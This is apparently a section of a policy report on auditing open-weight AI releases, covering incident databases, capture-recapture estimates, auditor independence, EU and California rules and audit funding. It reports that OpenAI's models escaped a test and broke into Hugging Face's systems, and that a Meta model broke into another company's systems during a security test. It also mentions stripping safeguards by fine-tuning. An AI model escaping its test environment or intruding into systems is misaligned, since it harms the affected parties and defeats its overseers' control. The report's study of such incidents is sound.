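Not all of these models are tools for crime. 10a Labs classed the other 75% of the programs as ambiguous, and members of r/LocalLLaMA said they used such models to write horror stories. The researchers also used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidate pages on Hugging Face, so the totals probably include some mistakes.

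### Incident databases

An incident database is a public list of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries come from news reports. The databases differ in what they accept, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no agreed definition of an incident as of July 2025. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and another list, AIAAIC, had 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). AIAAIC also includes controversies, so its higher total doesn't mean its search is more thorough.

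*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that databases that depend on the press miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those about large companies in English-speaking countries. These databases also give each event one entry, whatever its size. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a list of failures by AI agents, states that each event gets one record however many victims it has, and that the list's counts do not estimate how often such failures happen.

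A few database entries can greatly change an estimate of how many harmful conversations chatbots have had about suicide. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve were about individuals, three described safety tests, and three drew on broad statements, including one by OpenAI about its users. Almost all of the increase in estimated cases therefore came from the entries that weren't about individuals.

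Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of reported incidents combines how often AI causes harm, how much people use it and how likely someone is to report the harm. Suppose the count triples in a year, while use and the share of incidents that journalists report both double. The rate of harm per use has then fallen by a quarter, because 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75.

For self-driving cars, researchers can check the press-based entries against better records, because California requires companies to report incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used the AI Incident Database to infer when the risk from these cars had entered a new phase, then repeated the analysis with the state's records. The two sets of results agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.062). Researchers can't run the same check for deepfakes because no such records exist.

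### Complaints and court cases

Hotlines and the police see cases that never reach the news. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse. A hotline can examine only the images that people report or its own staff find, so its figures omit people who keep such images to themselves. Police figures rise when a new law creates an offence or a force assigns more officers to it, even if the number of crimes stays the same.

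Court cases are few but can produce the best evidence, because a judge can order a company to hand over its records. Mengesha and colleagues mention lawsuits by families who allege that chatbots without adequate safeguards contributed to a relative's death. An auditor should record these as allegations until a court rules, which may never happen if the parties settle. If the user ran an open model at home, the only copy of the conversation may be on the user's computer.

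### Estimating what nobody recorded

An auditor can use the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a version of it to reports of deaths at sea. No published estimate of this kind seems to exist for AI incident databases, so the following example uses invented numbers.

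One list has 120 incidents, the other has 90, and 30 are on both. The second list therefore contains 30 of the first list's 120 incidents, or 25%. If it also caught 25% of all incidents, its 90 entries are a quarter of the total:

120 × 90 / 30 = 360

The lists contain 180 different incidents between them, so another 180 are on neither. A standard correction for small numbers gives a total of 354, with a 95% confidence interval of about 268 to 440.

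That interval allows only for chance. It assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that rely on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose there were really 800 incidents, of which 200 appeared in major English-language newspapers:

| | In major newspapers | Not in major newspapers | Total |
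|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| On the first list | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| On the second list | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| On both | 29 | 1 | 30 |

Within each group, the overlap is what chance would produce (80 × 72 / 200 ≈ 29 and 40 × 18 / 600 ≈ 1). But an auditor who sees only the totals would calculate 360, less than half the true number.

The estimate can also be too high if the editors of the second list avoid incidents that the first already covers, because this shrinks the overlap. With 15 shared incidents instead of 30, the estimate would be 720.

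An auditor can report how the estimate changes with the assumption. If being on the first list makes an incident *k* times as likely to be on the second, the estimated total is 120 + 240*k*.

| *k* | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 360 |
| 2 | 600 |
| 3 | 840 |

The auditor can't tell from the two lists alone which value of *k* is right. A third list would help the auditor detect some kinds of dependence, but the estimate would still rest on an assumption the auditor can't test with the data.

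Matching entries is also difficult because two databases may describe the same event with different names and dates. If the auditor fails to match five of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 360 to 432.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how badly such problems can affect the method, using three incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and a complete record of the true number. In one setting, 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true number when the entries had exact identifiers, but only 40% did when Theodoro matched entries by what the agent had done. In another test, two of the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that the third couldn't detect. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before, so the error couldn't be detected from the result.

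Even with independent lists and perfect matching, the estimate covers only incidents that had some chance of getting onto a list. It leaves out cases where a person never learns that someone made a fake picture of them.

### From an output to a release

To show that an open release caused a harm, an auditor has to establish that the model produced the output, that the output caused the harm, and that the harm would not have happened without the release.

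Linking an output to a model is hard because incident reports often leave out technical details, as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes. A program that recognises a model's style can help, but its false alarms may outnumber its correct matches. Suppose it detects 90% of the pictures from one derivative model and wrongly flags 5% of all others. If 200 of 10,000 reported fake pictures came from that derivative, the program would flag 180 of those and 490 others. Only about 27% of the flagged pictures would be from the derivative.

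The auditor can use the deployer's records to investigate whether the model caused the harm. Suppose a lender's system wrongly rejected an applicant. The auditor could rerun the application with the lender's instructions and a different model, then with the original model and different instructions. If only changing the instructions corrects the decision, the lender's set-up is the more likely cause. Incident databases rarely support this analysis. *Whose Risks Count?*, for example, links each incident to the provider and deployer of the AI system but not to whoever supplied the model inside it.

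The last step is to ask what people would have used if the model had not been released. This is the marginal-risk question again, now with data from after the release. Hawkins and colleagues found a jump in new "Celebrity" models on Civitai in August 2024, the month Flux came out. Flux is a plausible cause, but Stable Diffusion was already available, and some people may have switched from it.

The auditor needs figures for all tools before and after the release to separate new harm from harm by people who only switched tools. Suppose people made 1,000 fake pictures a month before a new model came out and 1,600 afterwards, 900 of them with the new model. Pictures from older tools fell from 1,000 to 700, so 300 of the 900 probably replaced pictures people would have made anyway. The release could account for the other 600. If the total was already on course to reach 1,200, the release could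 account for only 400.

### What would narrow the gap

Several kinds of new data would make effects easier to measure, and each has a cost in privacy.

| Proposal | What it would add | What it would still miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies report traffic for each model | Use across many companies | Private machines | Low for large totals, higher for small groups or for the content of requests |
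| Companies must report serious incidents | Cases that the press never covers | Harm that nobody notices or traces to AI | Reports can identify victims |
| Deployers give auditors random samples of their records | Error rates in real use | Deployers that the auditor doesn't know about | Auditors read documents about real people |
| Online platforms give researchers data | How far fake pictures and messages spread | Private sharing, and often which model someone used | Researchers see posts by people who never agreed to take part |

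Hubs already hold some of this information. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives publishers a record of every request for their own models. Each record includes the time, the country, the city or region, and a coded version of the user's identity or internet address. The code hides the user's name but can still link one person's requests, and someone who downloads an unusual model in a small town might be easy to identify. The hub could reduce that risk by publishing only the monthly number of different downloaders in each country, and leaving out countries with fewer than, say, 20.

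Hosting companies would need a common rule for counting tokens in their reports. OpenRouter passes requests on to other hosts, so adding its figures to theirs would count the same tokens twice. The companies should also name the exact model and the model it was derived from, or use of derivatives will remain hidden.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Miller and colleagues' study, recommends that an independent body collect both compulsory and voluntary incident reports. Existing legal duties cover few open-model incidents. If reports of the same incident had the same identification number, auditors could match two lists reliably and estimate how many incidents both had missed. Removing a victim's name may not protect their identity, because the details of a well-known deepfake case can reveal who they are.

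To study everyday harm, auditors most need samples from deployers. The Canton of Ticino, for example, could let an auditor read 150 randomly chosen translations in its offices and take away only the number of errors. Asking everyone named in the documents for consent would protect them better, but if people with tax disputes or medical problems refused more often, the error rate would no longer represent the canton's translations as a whole.

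## Who can audit, with what powers and money

Developers, hosting companies and deployers can refuse to share the evidence that an open release leaves out. To get it, an auditor needs their agreement or a legal power to demand it. The auditor also needs money from someone who does not control the audit's result.

### Five kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Funding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
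| Academics | High, unless a developer funds the work or employs a co-author | Deep knowledge of one method | Grants, often short | Public files; private ones by invitation |
| Non-profits | Depends on their donors | Strong on one subject, such as copyright or dangerous capabilities | Donations, sometimes contracts | Public files; a few get early access |
| Commercial auditors | The client pays and can go elsewhere next year | Broad teams with set procedures | Fees | Private files, under contract |
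| Hubs | Low, since they need developers to publish there | Good knowledge of files, little of effects | Subscriptions and hosting | Download and upload records that nobody else has |
| State institutes | Independent of developers but not of their government | Often strong on security | Taxes | Early access by agreement; some can demand it |

Individual auditors may not fit this pattern. One of the academics who tested hosting companies' copies of Llama had co-founded one of the companies that passed. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, does not depend on developers for money, but it is part of a department that wants American companies to lead in AI.

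The hub Hugging Face has a different conflict of interest. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI responsible and instead worked with it to repair the damage, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. This partnership leaves Hugging Face poorly placed to audit OpenAI's models, though it may have been the quickest way to fix the problem.

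Few auditors can answer every question about a release. A university group could search the training data of Apertus, the Swiss open model, but would need professional translators to judge the Canton of Ticino's documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors fill such gaps by subcontracting or forming consortia.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, or hire several and publish only the most favorable report. Suppose each audit has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the developer privately commissions five independent audits, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Readers who see only that audit can't tell whether the others found the fault. Registering every audit publicly before it starts would let readers see which reports were withheld.

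Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that all auditors work on standard terms so developers can't shop around for easier ones, and that staff wait a set period before moving between a developer and an auditor. They also want new ways of paying auditors, since an auditor who depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to soften its findings. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditor.

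The contract also determines what the public learns. Developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of audits that use private information, and outsiders rarely see the terms. An auditor should therefore settle publication rights before starting. The contract can reasonably let the developer correct factual errors by a fixed date and remove personal data or attack instructions, but it should not let the developer remove the conclusion, and it should require the published version to mark every cut.

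An auditor who uses only public files doesn't need such a contract. Letting the developer correct mistakes is still sensible, but the developer can't stop publication without a court order.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or from a company, that researchers who follow agreed rules will not be prosecuted, sued or banned for their work. Auditors need this protection because their tests can look like attacks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary queries to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or defeat its safeguards. An auditor also tries to extract training data when checking whether a model reveals phone numbers it was trained on.

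Auditors who download the weights avoid some of these problems, because the developer can't cut off access by closing their account. But a hosting company may still forbid such tests in its terms of use, a dataset may contain illegal images, and privacy law applies to the personal data that auditors copy.

A company's promise not to sue auditors covers only its own legal claims. OpenAI could make this promise for tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss, but it could not waive the rights of a person whose résumé is in the training data. If an anonymous user made a model by merging three others, there may be nobody to make the promise. Only legislation could protect auditors in these cases.

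Brundage and colleagues would limit the safe harbour to auditors who follow established good practice, and want to avoid a "liability gap". An auditor who carelessly published thousands of medical records, for instance, should still have to compensate the victims. A safe harbour also gives no right to see private files, so a researcher with full legal protection can still be refused access.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

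The investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how little an outside auditor may be able to do without legal powers. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external inquiry, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and investigated seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

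Three researchers working for six days had 18 working days in total, or about two and a half for each of the seven questions. The agreed list of questions probably limited them more than the time did. If they had found signs of an earlier break-in that none of the questions covered, they would have had no authority to pursue it. Without access to the main model, they also couldn't test whether it would behave the same way again.

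OpenAI had legitimate reasons to keep some details private, such as methods other attackers could copy, and the limits don't make the answers wrong. But readers can't judge whether the removed passages would have changed the conclusion.

If the model had been open-weight, the researchers could have queried it without permission. They would still have needed OpenAI's logs and test software to reconstruct what happened, and Hugging Face's records to measure the damage.

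### Open-source duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they have systemic risk. The table is based on the European Commission's FAQ.

| Duty of the developer | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
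| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a training-content summary | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft | No | Yes |

To qualify, the developer must not charge for the model and must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. A licence that forbids some uses would probably not qualify. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out.

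A developer can qualify for the exemption without publishing its training data. A company that released a model today as DeepSeek released R1, with an MIT licence but almost no data, could avoid having to document its training for the authorities, even though outsiders couldn't inspect the training either. The exemption makes more sense for Apertus, since anyone can examine most of what the documentation would describe.

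The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or pictures or video from text. The threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations.

| Model | Estimated operations | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.4 × 10²² | Probably not a general-purpose model, so none of these duties |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with the exemption |
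| The same size, trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk, so no exemption |

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

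Most people who modify a model have none of these duties. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger Apertus model, that would mean further training on about 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of medical text takes less than a hundredth of a percent of the original compute but could greatly change the model's advice. The guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could apply a different test.

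### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can:

1. request documents and information from the developer;
2. evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it, including the source code (European Commission's *Article 92*);
3. ask the developer to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission's *Article 93*);
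4. impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to appoint experts means that the developer does not choose the auditor. Under draft procedural rules, the Commission could make demands including weights, internal access and hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. For an open-weight model, the experts would gain most from unpublished data, internal test results and any more capable version that the developer has not released.

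It is unclear how early the Commission can act. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But according to Huxiu's commentary, the Act's definition excludes models still in research and development, so the duties may not apply until the developer puts the model on the market. The Commission could still have a closed model's service switched off after that, but even the first day on the market may be too late for open weights, because others may already have downloaded them.

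Outsiders can't order an evaluation, but 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, that any person or organisation may file a complaint about a suspected violation within the AI Office's remit. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. An auditor who finds that a training-content summary is false can therefore send the evidence to the Office, which can demand the underlying records.

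### The first requests for information

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, which technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the training-content summary or had not answered informal questions.

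If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying. The questions about theft and monitoring suit closed models better, since a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them.

Virkkunen named no recipients, so no official source has confirmed that any open-weight developer received a request. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. OpenAI and Google both publish some open-weight models, but the safety questions followed incidents involving closed ones. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba may have been among the 30 or more companies that had to answer questions about copyright, since neither seemed to have published a summary by early August. DeepSeek's summary was online by December, which either a Commission request or the start of enforcement could explain.

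*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute use and test results. Verification matters for open models too, because a developer that understates its training compute could keep an exemption it has no right to. An outsider can count the parameters in the published weights but usually has to trust the developer's count of training tokens.

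### California's laws

California has one law on training data and another on the most advanced models. The first, AB 2013, covers both free and paid systems and defines developers to include people who substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it. It therefore applies to many makers of derivative models whom the EU's one-third rule leaves out, though its enforcement is weak.

The second law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later rounds of training. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Apertus and DeepSeek-R1 are usually estimated to be far below it. Developers of models above the SB 53 threshold must publish information about their risk assessments and report "critical safety incidents", whether or not they release the weights.

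That reporting duty covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, according to Goyal and colleagues. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and injured nobody, so OpenAI did not have to report it. Incidents that warn of worse ones may therefore go unreported.

### The US voluntary review

The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review of advanced models, though few details are public. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models, which many American companies use.

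Supporters argue that open models increase competition and let small companies adapt a model to their needs. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a mistake, but thinks they should face the same review as closed ones. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and he sees no reason why that should exempt the new version from testing.

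Reviewing an open model's safeguards can be useful even though users can remove them in minutes. The review can also test altered versions of the model, and the results could be used to warn software makers or hospitals even if the government can't prevent the release. MacCarthy instead defends such reviews by arguing that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training a copy on their answers. This argument is weak, because a closed model's developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or ban the customer.

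Critics also doubt that a government could enforce a ban on a model that fails. MacCarthy argues that American law can reach hubs such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run models. Such enforcement would probably work best for very large models, since few people own the sixteen data-centre chips that the full DeepSeek-R1 needs. It would do little about models that run on a laptop or on servers in other countries. For those, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China and making compliance with safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States.

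### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a private system of audits for companies with the most advanced models. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims, then publish a conclusion with one of four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on the company's information and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as the starting point for all advanced developers |
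| AAL-2 | More private information, less trust in the company's statements, and a wider look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller check of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Under the proposal, a model is advanced if it is no more than a year behind the best, so leading open-weight models, which recent estimates put three to ten months behind, would be included. An accreditation scheme would certify auditors, and a separate body would supervise them. Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or test products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and might gain work if it is adopted. This makes the supervisory body more important, but it is not a reason to reject the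 proposal.

The whole scheme could apply to an open-weight release by a single company, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Z.ai's GLM models. The auditor could interview staff, read internal test results and check how the company decided to publish the weights.

It fits Apertus less well, because two universities and a supercomputing centre share responsibility, outside groups assembled much of the data, and other companies host the model. The auditor would have to ask each organisation for its records and state which ones refused. An anonymous merge of several models has no staff to interview or management to assess.

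The rules on independence, clear reports, repeatable tests and stating how much assurance a conclusion carries work for any release, but other parts need changing for open models. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when a product changes. Published weights don't change, so a test score for a pinned version stays valid, but a finding that its safeguards hold could become wrong when someone invents a better attack. Protecting weights from theft has no purpose after release, but the developer still has to protect its signing key and its account on the hub.

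Open releases can also provide unusually strong evidence for some claims. If an auditor replayed all of the training of Gensyn's OPEN-1B and every step matched, that would rule out deception about which data produced the weights, without any private access. Few closed developers could offer equally strong evidence on this point, though the replay would not be an AAL-4 audit, because that level covers the whole organisation.

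### Who pays to audit a volunteer project

A volunteer project may have no income, and no developer's budget from which to pay an auditor. The cost depends mostly on people's time. Suppose volunteers have trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and published the data, its order and the checkpoints. At $2 an hour per chip, repeating the whole training would cost about $117,000. A less ambitious audit could include:

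- memorisation tests across the whole training run, at about 1.3% of its cost, or $1,500;
- one replay of 0.1% of the training, for about $120;
- a rerun of the reported tests, for perhaps $500.

That comes to roughly $2,100 for computing. If one skilled person works on the audit for three months at $10,000 a month, the total is about $32,000.

Organisations that use the model have the clearest reason to pay for an audit. If 40 of them shared the cost, each would pay $800. But each would also benefit if the other 39 paid, so they may all wait. Governments could avoid this by paying for an audit when they adopt a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audit requirements into public purchasing, although their recommendation is meant for advanced AI companies. A requirement that made the volunteers pay could exclude them from public purchasing.

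Foundations and state institutes can also pay, as Mozilla did for the study that graded EU training-content summaries. Hosting companies earn money from free models and could contribute, but they would prefer a favorable result. Whoever pays, it would help to put the money in a fund whose managers choose the auditor and publish the report regardless of the result.

### What an adverse finding can achieve

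Old copies of a model survive after an audit finds a problem, as old copies of LAION's dataset did. But the developer can still publish a corrected version, hubs can remove the files or add a warning, and hosting companies and deployers can switch models.

The effect of an audit finding depends on whether users want the fault fixed. Suppose a medical model gives dangerous doses and has 100,000 users: 70,000 through hosting companies, 25,000 on their employers' servers and 5,000 on their own computers. If every host drops the model and employers serving 15,000 people replace it, 15% of the users remain. Most of the harm may stop, because users don't want wrong doses. If an audit instead finds that a model makes convincing fake nude pictures, the remaining users may be the people who want to misuse it.

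Legal remedies have the same limit. The Commission can ask a developer to recall a model, but a recall does not delete downloaded files. A fine could reach €15 million even for a company with no profits, but it would not undo the release. The rules for general-purpose models do not cover most makers of derivatives, and action against deployers often depends on national authorities. 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the Commission their contact point for AI enforcement.

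A report of a fault should identify the affected files by their hashes and list the known derivatives, so that hosts and deployers can find their copies. The auditor should also test some of those derivatives, since fine-tuning may have removed the fault or made it worse. If the fault makes the model dangerous, the auditor should warn the main hubs and hosting companies before publishing, as it should when it finds illegal material in a dataset.
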